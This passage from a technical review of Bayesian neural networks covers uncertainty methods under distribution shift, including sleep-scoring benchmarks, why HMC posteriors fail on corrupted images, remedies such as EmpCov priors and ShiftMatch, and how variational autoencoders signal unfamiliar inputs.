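On familiar mice, the best methods improved macro-F1 by 2.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.4 for CNN-GRU. Under shift, the largest gains were 6.5 and 2.6 points. The deep ensemble had the best average log score for both networks, but MultiSWAG had the best average rank when the methods were ranked separately on each group of animals.

Results on familiar animals again did not reliably predict results under shift. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWA tied for the best score on familiar mice but gained only 0.6 points over the MAP solution on shifted recordings. The deep ensemble was slightly worse on familiar mice but gained 2.6 points over MAP on shifted recordings.

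The last-layer Laplace approximation matched the MAP solution to every reported digit. The training set had 3.5 million labelled windows, so the Gaussian over the last layer was probably too narrow to change the predictions noticeably. Its samples still disagreed very slightly, and for CNN-GRU this disagreement alone detected shifted recordings with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for total entropy. For U-Sleep, it did worse than total entropy.

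Calibration improved less consistently than the log scores did. For U-Sleep, the ECE under shift fell from 0.077 with the MAP solution to 0.047 with the deep ensemble. For CNN-GRU, it fell only from 0.071 to 0.066 with the deep ensemble, and it was 0.072 with MultiSWAG. The better log scores for CNN-GRU must therefore come more from correct answers and fewer extreme errors than from a closer match between confidence and accuracy. Mean-field variational inference gave U-Sleep a better log score than the MAP solution but a worse ECE, at 0.100.

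Some of these differences may be due to chance. The results for single networks are averages over five training runs, and the 95 per cent interval for U-Sleep's MAP solution extends 4.4 points either side of its macro-F1. The intervals for ensembles are much narrower, but Sørensen and colleagues warn that they are probably too narrow, because the ensembles all came from the same pool of 20 networks.

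The study also tested whether predictive entropy was useful for detecting recordings from the shifted groups and for selective prediction, which means withholding the least certain answers. It scored selective prediction by the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better).

| Method | Detection AUROC, U-Sleep | Detection AUROC, CNN-GRU | Risk-coverage area, U-Sleep | Risk-coverage area, CNN-GRU |
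|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| SWA | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| SGLD | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.048 |

The deep ensemble halved the risk-coverage area for U-Sleep. It reduced the overall error rate under shift by less, from 15.4 to 11.0 per cent, so its uncertainty estimates were also better at separating wrong answers from right ones. For comparison, withholding the MAP solution's answers in random order would give an area of 0.152.

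With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA was the best of the nine methods at detecting shifted recordings but no better than the MAP solution at selective prediction. It assigned higher entropy to unfamiliar recordings but did not concentrate that entropy on its errors. None of the nine methods matched the AUROC of 0.88 that the sleep-scoring tool Spindle achieved without Bayesian averaging.

Entropy was less reliable at finding artefacts, which are stretches where the signal was disturbed. U-Sleep's MAP solution had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. The best method, SGLD, reached 0.66. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWA raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.71.

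Averaging over networks did not consistently improve the detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed. Every method had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77, and several did no better than the MAP solution. This may be because scorers disagree mainly when the recording is ambiguous. A single network can already learn to be unsure about such windows, and averaging mostly adds uncertainty about which network is right.

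The study covers a single task, and its shifted groups are small. Laboratory, equipment, species and scoring habits often changed together, so the study cannot show which of these changes the methods were robust to. The largest gains required ten training runs, but SWAG, which needs only one, still improved macro-F1 and log score under shift for both networks.

### Bayesian inference or just averaging?

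Averaging improves predictions even if the networks have nothing to do with a posterior. Write t for the ideal prediction, which gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. For any set of M predictions with average p̄,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - t\rVert^2}_{\text{average Brier score}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - t\rVert^2}_{\text{Brier score of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

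If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62 when the first class is correct, or 0.82 on average. The average of the two predictions, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 equals their disagreement. An ensemble therefore always has a lower Brier score than the average of its members' scores, though not necessarily lower than its best member's, and it gains most where its members disagree most.

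This helps explain why the gains are larger under shift. On familiar mice, U-Sleep's average Brier score was 0.094 for single networks and 0.070 for the deep ensemble. On shifted recordings, the scores were 0.242 and 0.162. The improvement was about three times as large under shift, which implies that the networks disagreed about three times as much.

Bayes' rule would add a way to choose which networks to average and how to weight them, but there is little sign that this accounts for the gains. Jordahn and colleagues obtained nearly equal weights, which suggests that no basin deserved much more weight than another, although all their networks had the same architecture and training procedure.

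Closeness to the posterior also predicted accuracy poorly. Seligmann and colleagues measured how far each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 were from those of HMC, using the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. On the most strongly corrupted images, Monte Carlo dropout was closer to HMC than the deep ensemble was (0.277 versus 0.310), but it was 62.9 per cent accurate, compared with 73.3 per cent for the ensemble. HMC was even less accurate, for reasons the next section explains. Some researchers doubt that these HMC samples represent the true posterior, so this evidence is not conclusive.

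Even the gains of a single-basin method may not come from averaging predictions. In the sleep study, SWA raised CNN-GRU's AUROC for detecting shifted recordings from 0.75 to 0.84, although it makes each prediction with one set of weights. Sampling around the same solution with SWAG gave 0.83, so the whole improvement came from moving to a different point in the basin.

Sampling did improve the predictions themselves. For a single U-Sleep network under shift, going from SWA to SWAG raised the log score from −0.435 to −0.376. With ten networks, the gain was only from −0.315 to −0.311, so most of the benefit disappeared once the ensemble was varied enough. For CNN-GRU, most of the benefit remained, with the log score rising by 0.035 for one network and 0.030 for ten. Local posterior structure can therefore still help an ensemble, but how much it helps depends on the architecture.

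## Why can a more exact posterior do worse under covariate shift?

A posterior assigns probability to every network that fits the training data well, including networks that behave erratically when the inputs change. Ordinary training avoids many of these networks because it shrinks any weight that the data don't determine. The more faithfully a method represents the posterior, the more these undetermined weights can harm its predictions under shift. Researchers noticed the problem when they tried to compute the posterior of a modern image classifier as accurately as possible.

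### The HMC experiment

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They left out data augmentation, the random flips and crops that usually enlarge a training set, because it would have made the posterior density random. Each sample took 70,248 passes over the training images, or about an hour on 512 TPU chips. They did three separate runs, called chains, and kept 240 samples from each after discarding the first 50. In total, this took over 60 million passes, compared with 500 for the ordinary network.

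The corrupted images in the table cover 16 corruptions at five intensities. Agreement is the share of those images on which a method chose the same class as HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement with HMC, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | – |
| SGD (MAP solution) | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
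| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

HMC is the most accurate method on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. On the strongest "pixelate" corruption, which makes images blocky, HMC was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP solution. A version of SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size agreed with HMC 80.9 per cent of the time, more often than plain SGLD did, but it was less accurate than plain SGLD on corrupted images, at 76.4 per cent.

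The same HMC samples detected unfamiliar inputs well. Their confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like CIFAR-10's, the two methods were almost equal (0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble). So the failure mainly concerns accuracy on images that people can still recognise.

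### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Their simplest example comes from handwritten digits, where the pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. Each first-layer unit multiplies such a "dead" pixel by a weight v, and the product is always zero. The likelihood therefore depends only on the other weights, written r below. If the prior treats v as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

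$$p(v, r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid r)\,p(r)\,p(v)$$

The posterior for v equals its prior, however many images the training set contains. The MAP solution sets v to the mode of its prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.

Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and at test time all these pixels take the value 0.5. They add to each first-layer unit the amount

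$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} 0.5\,v_i, \qquad \text{variance} = 100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1 = 25$$

Each unit therefore receives a random offset with a standard deviation of 5, and the offset differs between units and between samples from the posterior. Under the MAP solution the offset is zero. (The digit experiments used a prior variance of 0.01, which would give a standard deviation of 0.5.)

Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the effect of the offsets, even though they are as often negative as positive, because the network is nonlinear. For example, without the corruption, a ReLU unit with an input of −1 outputs zero. With the random offset added to that input, its average output is about 1.5. More samples don't remove this distortion. On brightened digits, going from 100 to 1,200 HMC samples raised accuracy only from 22.3 to 23.4 per cent.

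### From dead pixels to linear dependence

Pixels need not be black to cause the problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training image. Their joint contribution to a unit is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The last term is always zero in training, so the data don't constrain the difference w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior distribution. If noise makes the two pixels differ by 1, and the weights have unit prior variance, this term adds a random offset to the unit with a standard deviation of 0.71. The MAP solution sets w₁ = w₂, so the term stays zero.

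The general result covers any linear relation that holds for all training inputs:

$$\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$$

If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, then for each unit with weights wⱼ and bias b, the combination Σcⱼwⱼ − c₀b has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior, while MAP sets it to zero. The proof reduces this case to the dead pixel by treating the bias as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1 and rotating the coordinates. The rotation leaves the prior unchanged and turns the linear relation among the inputs into a single coordinate that is always zero.

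An approximate relation is nearly as bad. In linear regression with prior and noise variances of 1, if a feature's training values have a standard deviation of 0.001, the precision of its weight after 60,000 examples is 1 + 60,000 × 0.000001 = 1.06, so its posterior variance is still 0.94. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior variance would be 0.0017.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this on digits using principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the low-variance directions, the HMC weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images along either the 50 highest-variance or the 50 lowest-variance directions. The two methods performed about equally well with noise along the highest-variance directions. Noise along the lowest-variance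 directions barely affected the MAP solution but made the Bayesian average perform worse, as the theory predicts.

A convolutional layer has no weight tied to a particular border pixel, because it slides the same small filter over the whole image. However, this is equivalent to applying a fully connected layer to every small patch, so the same result holds if all the training patches satisfy a linear relation. Later layers can also have this problem. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image, the training data don't determine its outgoing weights, yet those weights affect the prediction when a corruption activates the unit.

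### Which corruptions do the damage

According to the theory, corruptions do harm when they push inputs in directions where the training data hardly vary. Gaussian noise adds variance in every direction, including these. Shifting a digit sideways leaves the distribution of its patches unchanged, so it should do little harm to a convolutional network. As predicted, HMC on convolutional networks was most competitive when digits were shifted, rotated, sheared or rescaled, and did badly under noise. On CIFAR-10, four kinds of noise reduced HMC's accuracy below that of the MAP solution.

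These are the accuracies of a small fully connected network on digits:

| Test digits | MAP (%) | Mean-field (%) | HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC loses by far the most under added noise and brightness changes, both of which light up the dead pixels. It also trails MAP on blurred and rescaled digits, but mean-field inference loses almost as much there, so undetermined weights are probably not the main reason for those losses.

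Brightness and fog harm convolutional networks in another way. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If the result is negative everywhere, the next ReLU outputs zero and the feature is lost. With one common prior, the Bayesian network did no better than guessing on both corruptions, while the deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

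Changes of domain gave mixed results. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, HMC was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, a photograph dataset that shares nine of its classes, HMC beat MAP but not the deep ensemble. HMC also beat MAP in a test of spurious correlation, in which ten added pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards. Convolutional networks reached 64 per cent accuracy with HMC, 49 with MAP and 73 with the ensemble. The misleading pixels varied in the training data, so the theory of undetermined weights gives no reason to expect MAP to win.

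Very small training sets also leave many directions undetermined, even if the test data come from the same distribution. With 50 labelled digits, HMC was 53.4 per cent accurate and MAP was 66.4 per cent accurate. With 1,000, both were about 90 per cent accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* reports an advantage for Bayesian scores in detection, which is consistent with these results because random responses to new inputs can reduce accuracy and still show that the inputs are new.

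### Why cruder methods and linear models escape

Deep ensembles average the predictions of several MAP solutions, and in each one the regulariser has shrunk the undetermined weights towards zero. SWAG fits its Gaussian to the last part of an SGD run, when the regulariser has already shrunk those weights, so the Gaussian is narrow in their direction. Monte Carlo dropout only switches off parts of a network close to a MAP solution, and if the whole network is insensitive to a dead pixel, its parts generally are too.

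SGD remained fairly robust even when Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues removed the regulariser, because the weights that the data didn't determine stayed at their small starting values. Larger starting weights made the networks less robust to most corruptions. This supports the explanation, since the harm again came from large weights that training had not changed.

The inaccuracy of mean-field inference partly protects it under covariate shift. In the example with two equal pixels, suppose the model is a linear regression with unit prior and noise variances, and the squares of the shared pixel value sum to 99 over the training data. The exact posterior has a small variance for w₁ + w₂ but a variance of 2 for w₁ − w₂. Independent Gaussians must give the sum and the difference the same variance. Variational inference makes both small, with a variance of 0.01 for each weight and 0.02 for their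 difference.

A weight on a pixel that is exactly zero has no such link to other weights, so mean-field inference should make its posterior match its prior and fail as HMC does. Yet the mean-field network beat MAP on brightened digits. This may be because the study standardised its images, which can turn the black pixels' zeros into a nonzero constant. The weights on those pixels would then be linked to the bias, and their independent Gaussians would again become narrow. SGLD's robustness is harder to explain, since the noise it adds at each step should also spread weights that the data don't determine towards the prior.

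Models that are linear in their weights avoid this problem for a different reason. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior mean equals the MAP solution, and random offsets with mean zero do cancel when averaged. If the 100 dead pixels light up, the predicted value stays the same while its variance rises by 25. The model keeps its accuracy, and the higher variance signals that the input is unfamiliar, as one would want from a Bayesian network.

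### Changing the prior

If undetermined weights keep their prior, a better prior should help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose EmpCov, short for empirical covariance, which gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of the training patches for a convolutional layer. α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is ε. With ε = 0.0001, the offset from the 100 dead pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5. The prior uses the training inputs but not the labels.

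The EmpCov prior improved HMC on most corruptions for fully connected networks on digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. For convolutional networks on digits, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. Heavier-tailed priors that do not depend on the inputs, such as Laplace and Student-t, did not solve the problem.

EmpCov does not help with every shift. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with EmpCov still did worse than MAP. On digits, EmpCov barely helped convolutional networks when brightness changed or fog was added, because it does not control the sum of a filter's weights. A second prior that favours sums near zero greatly improved accuracy on those two corruptions but not under Gaussian noise. EmpCov also did not help with spurious correlations. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the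 prior allowed large weights on them, and the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that an older prior, Zellner's g-prior, uses the inverse of the covariance matrix and so, unlike EmpCov, allows larger weights in directions with little variance. They suspect that this suits data whose informative features have very different scales, whereas in images the low-variance directions are probably uninformative. EmpCov, like MAP, therefore assumes that low-variance directions can be ignored. If a machine's alarm signal stayed at zero throughout training and then goes off in use, a MAP network will ignore it and may remain just as confident. A Bayesian network's predictions will become erratic, but the disagreement between its samples could warn the user.

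### Correcting the inputs instead

Wang and Aitchison's own method, ShiftMatch, leaves the prior unchanged. At test time, it transforms each layer's features so that their means and spatial correlations across a test batch match those of the training features. For example, if a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training but mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the test batch, the value 5 becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The transformation doesn't change the training features, so the posterior stays the same and Wang and Aitchison could reuse the published HMC samples.

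| Accuracy gain at the strongest corruption | SGD | Deep ensemble | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching means and variances only | 8.2 | 10.6 | 21.9 |
| ShiftMatch | 13.1 | 12.4 | 24.6 |

With ShiftMatch, HMC and the ensemble were about equally accurate. HMC gained more percentage points, as expected if undetermined weights caused its failure, but it also started from lower accuracy. Matching only the input images helped much less than matching every layer, which suggests that a first-layer prior like EmpCov cannot remove the whole problem.

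ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, which the other methods don't use. It helped less when half of each batch was clean. With ShiftMatch, HMC's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs hardly changed for CIFAR-100 (0.851 to 0.848) and rose for house numbers (0.874 to 0.920), even though ShiftMatch makes such inputs look familiar.

### Cold posteriors

Another remedy is to sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power:

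$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

This is called a cold posterior, with T as the temperature. Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian networks need one even without distribution shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed most of that effect to data augmentation, but found that cooling could help under shift. In the dead-pixel example, it helps by shrinking the offset. Raising a Gaussian to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so at T = 0.01 the standard deviation of the offset falls from 5 to 0.5. As T approaches zero, the samples concentrate around the MAP solution.

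In a small network on digits with Gaussian noise, a posterior temperature of T = 0.001 closed the gap between HMC and SGD. However, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy on digits with added brightness or stripes, and made little difference on average. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors also made predictions on clean images significantly worse.

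More randomness can also help, provided that the network trains with it. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) use a single value for each weight but multiply the signals into and out of each hidden unit by random numbers. To fit the training data despite this noise, the network has to tolerate disturbances similar to those caused by corrupted inputs. On CIFAR-10, a version with more noise had better log scores than one with less, on clean images and at all five levels of corruption. The random weights on dead pixels don't train this tolerance because they never affect a training prediction.

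### Was the posterior exact?

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) doubt that the ResNet-20 runs were long enough to represent the true posterior. All three chains predicted the same class for 90 per cent of the clean test images, but for fewer than 60 per cent under some corruptions. When they resampled a single chain, the resampled versions agreed on more than 94 per cent of images, so the small number of samples per chain does not fully explain the disagreement. Each chain had therefore probably explored only part of the posterior, and further chains might have changed the average.

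This makes the ResNet-20 result weaker evidence about exact inference, and the 44 per cent figure may partly reflect incomplete sampling. It doesn't affect the argument about undetermined weights, which is a mathematical result about the exact posterior. How much of the ResNet-20's failure that argument explains is uncertain, because the direct tests used much smaller networks.

Sharma and colleagues also ran HMC on small regression networks, where sampling is easier. They first found the MAP solution, then sampled only some of the weights, starting with the largest, and kept the rest fixed. Sampling more weights helped at first, whether the test data came from the training distribution or from a gap in the middle of the training range. After that, sampling even more made little difference on data from the training distribution but made predictions worse in the gap.

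Randomness in the early layers is not harmful in itself. On both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SWAG had consistently better log scores when restricted to the input layer and first block than when applied to all the weights. SWAG's distribution is narrow in the directions that the data don't determine, so it can vary the early layers without adding the large random offsets that HMC does.

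## How does a variational autoencoder signal that an input is unfamiliar?

A VAE learns to reconstruct each training input from its latent code. An unfamiliar input can stand out because the VAE reconstructs it badly, gives it an unusual code or assigns it a low probability. These signals don't require labels. They also seem more directly relevant to detection than a classifier's uncertainty, since a VAE models the inputs themselves.

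### From input to code and back

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed the VAE independently. The VAE models each input x as the result of two random draws. The first draw is a code z from a standard Gaussian, the prior p(z). A neural network called the decoder then turns z into a distribution over inputs, p(x | z), and x is drawn from that distribution. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white. For real-valued data, it can output a mean and a variance for each pixel.

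The probability density that the model assigns to an input, called its likelihood from here on, averages over all codes:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

This integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. A VAE therefore uses amortised inference, as VIDS does. A second network, the encoder, takes x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. These define a Gaussian q(z | x) that approximates the true posterior p(z | x).

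For one input, the ELBO becomes

$$\ln p(x) \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(x \mid z)\bigr]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}$$

The reconstruction term is high when codes drawn from the encoder lead the decoder back to x. For one coordinate of the code, the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\bigr)$$

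which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 2.32 nats. Of these, 2 nats come from the distance of the mean from zero and 0.32 from the narrow spread. The divergence of a longer code is the sum over its coordinates.

Each training step encodes a batch of inputs, draws a code for each with the reparametrisation trick, decodes the codes, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise the ELBO. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough with batches of about 100.

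### The signals of a trained VAE

A trained VAE offers several scores for a new input:

| Signal | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Decode the mean code and take the squared distance to the input |
| Reconstruction probability | Average the decoder's log-probability of the input over codes drawn from the encoder |
| Divergence | Take the ELBO's second term for this input |
| Encoder variance | Read off σ² from the encoder |
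| Decoder variance | Read off the variance that the decoder outputs for each pixel |
| Code density | Evaluate the code under the distribution of the training data's codes |
| Likelihood | Estimate p(x) by importance sampling |

A small example shows how these scores can disagree. Suppose each image has two pixels, the code is a single number z, and the decoder predicts the value z for both pixels, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Familiar images therefore have two similar pixels. Because this decoder is linear, the model is a case of factor analysis, an older statistical method, and the true posterior has a formula. It is a Gaussian with mean 4(x₁ + x₂)/9 and variance 1/9. If the encoder outputs exactly this posterior, the scores are as follows:

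| Image | Mean code | Code spread σ | Squared reconstruction error | Divergence (nats) | ln p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.05 | −1.99 |
| (6, 6) | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 14.88 | −17.55 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 0.33 | 8.00 | 0.65 | −17.55 |

The last two images are equally improbable, but for different reasons. The image (6, 6) follows the pattern of equal pixels but is far too bright. Its divergence is very high, but its reconstruction error is unremarkable, since about 6 per cent of familiar images have a larger error. The image (2, −2) breaks the pattern, so the decoder cannot rebuild it, but its divergence is lower than that of the familiar image. The likelihood distinguishes both from the familiar image, but the spread of the code does not, because it is the same for all three.

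Code density is meant to improve on the divergence, which compares a code only with the prior. It averages the encoder's output over the N training inputs:

$$\bar q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z \mid x_n)$$

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) describes this score and a simpler one, which is the distance of an input's code from a thin shell around the origin. Codes drawn from the prior lie near this shell, as weight samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do. For a code with d coordinates, the shell's radius is about √(d − 1), or 7 when d = 50. A code at the origin has the highest density under the prior, and its mean adds nothing to the divergence, but hardly any draws from the prior land near it.

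### Estimating the likelihood

Rezende and colleagues estimate the likelihood by drawing K codes from the encoder and weighting them:

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x)}, \qquad z_k \sim q(z \mid x)$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder drawing some codes more often than others, so the estimate is right on average. Drawing codes from the prior would also be right on average, but very inefficient. When Rezende and colleagues mapped the true posteriors of some handwritten digits, very few draws from the prior fell in the regions of high posterior probability, while draws from the encoder were concentrated there.

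The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. With K = 1, its average is the ELBO, and *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that the bound never gets looser as K grows. But *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns that accuracy may require a prohibitive number of samples if the encoder's distribution is far from the true posterior. For example, if the encoder has the right spread but its mean is six standard deviations off, the ELBO is 18 nats too low, and only about one draw in a billion gets as far as the centre of the true posterior.

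The encoder is most likely to be this far off on unfamiliar inputs. The error makes their estimated likelihood under the model too low, which can accidentally help detection. Drawing more codes makes the estimate more accurate, but could therefore make detection worse. Even an exact likelihood can be a poor detector, as the next section explains.

### What the spread of the code means

The spread σ describes the range of codes that could have produced an input under one fixed model. If part of a handwritten digit is missing, the remaining strokes may fit both a 9 and a 7, so codes for both are plausible. Rezende and colleagues used this to fill in missing pixels. They set those pixels to random values, encoded the image, drew a code, decoded it, copied the result into the gaps, and repeated the process. Over 15 rounds, one digit changed from a 9 to a 7 and another from an 8 to a 6.

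Seeing the rest of the digit would narrow this spread, but training on more digits generally would not, so the spread is not epistemic uncertainty about the model. Every code passes through one decoder with fixed weights, so variation between codes cannot show whether a different decoder would fit the training data equally well. Glazunov and Zarras (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* that a VAE can capture epistemic uncertainty only by treating its weights as uncertain too.

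The spread doesn't measure familiarity either. If the decoder's output for pixel i is fᵢ(z), with a fixed noise variance s², the true posterior for a one-number code satisfies approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z}\right)^2$$

In the two-pixel example, this gives 1 + 2/0.25 = 9 for every image. In general, the spread is narrow wherever a small change to the code changes the picture a lot, so an unfamiliar image whose code falls in such a region gets a narrow spread.

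All this assumes an exact posterior. The encoder is a fixed network, and training corrects its errors only on the training inputs. Rezende and colleagues had to add noise to its inputs and sampled codes during training because it was otherwise inaccurate on unseen data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato warn that a single encoder will be confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs.

The hidden units in Kingma and Welling's encoder use the tanh function, which stays between −1 and 1. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, these units level off, so μ and σ approach constants and the divergence stops growing. In the two-pixel example, by contrast, the exact posterior's divergence grows without limit as the image gets brighter.

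Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how badly an encoder can fail on altered images. They trained a VAE on complete handwritten digits and fitted a linear classifier to its codes. The classifier was 96 per cent accurate on complete test digits, but its accuracy averaged 27 per cent when they randomly removed between 0 and 95 per cent of the pixels. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed. A different type of encoder, trained on images that the VAE generated, averaged 88 per cent on the same test, although it was also given the locations of the missing pixels.

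### Posterior collapse

Training can also end in posterior collapse, where the encoder outputs the prior (μ = 0 and σ = 1) for every input and the decoder does not use the code z. This happens when using the code would improve the reconstruction term by less than it would increase the divergence term. Decoders that predict each pixel from its neighbours are especially prone to collapse, since they can model images well without a code.

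Too much decoder noise has the same effect. In the two-pixel example, the training images have a variance of 2.25 in the direction in which both pixels change together. The noise accounts for 0.25 of this and the code for the other 2. If the user instead fixes the noise variance at 3, the noise alone exceeds the 2.25, and the best decoder outputs zero for both pixels whatever the code.

After this collapse, all three images have the same code and a divergence of zero, so no signal based on the code can distinguish them. The collapse also changes the likelihood, and ln p(x) becomes −3.27 for (1, 1), −14.94 for (6, 6) and −4.27 for (2, −2). The gap between the familiar image, (1, 1), and the one that breaks the pattern, (2, −2), shrinks from 15.6 nats to 1.0 because the model no longer represents that the two pixels are usually similar.

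Often only some coordinates of the code collapse. Kingma and Welling found that superfluous coordinates did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the ELBO, but collapsed coordinates can still cause detection errors. If 40 of 50 coordinates have collapsed, their means are zero, and the mean code of a typical familiar image has a length of about √10, or 3.2. A score based on distance from the shell of radius 7 would then make familiar images look unusual.

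### Badly fitted decoder variances

For a decoder with mean output f(z), a fixed noise variance s² and D pixels, the reconstruction term for one code is

$$\ln p(x \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert x - f(z)\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2)$$

The variance s² determines how many nats a given error adds to the loss. A squared error of 8 adds 1.3 nats when s² = 3, 16 nats when s² = 0.25, and 400 nats when s² = 0.01. Some users train with the plain sum of squared errors plus the divergence, which fixes s² at ½. If this value is too high for the data, the code may collapse. If it is too low, the divergence has little influence, so the codes can drift far from the prior, and tiny pixel errors dominate the likelihood.

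Letting the decoder learn a variance for each pixel creates another problem. The decoder can predict the constant border pixels of handwritten digits perfectly, so the training objective keeps improving as their variance shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds 2.3 nats per pixel to the log-likelihood, or 230 nats for 100 border pixels. If the standard deviation reaches 0.001 and a new scanner makes the border brighter by 0.01, the log-likelihood falls by 50 nats per border pixel and 5,000 nats in total. Any unusual shape in the middle of the image is likely to lower it far less. The detector would therefore respond strongly to a change that doesn't affect the digit. Setting a minimum variance prevents this, but someone has to choose its value.

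The decoder's learned variance is also a weak signal on its own. It reflects how unpredictable a pixel was among training images with similar codes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. It depends on the input only through the code, so an unfamiliar image with an ordinary code gets an ordinary variance.

### Unfamiliar images with ordinary scores

Reconstruction error can reveal an unfamiliar image only if the VAE reconstructs it poorly, and a powerful VAE may reconstruct it well. Braun and colleagues tested NVAE, a large model with many layers of codes, on photographs in which they had set some of the pixels to zero. NVAE often reproduced the gaps instead of filling them in. A detector that compares the reconstruction with the input would measure little error for such an image.

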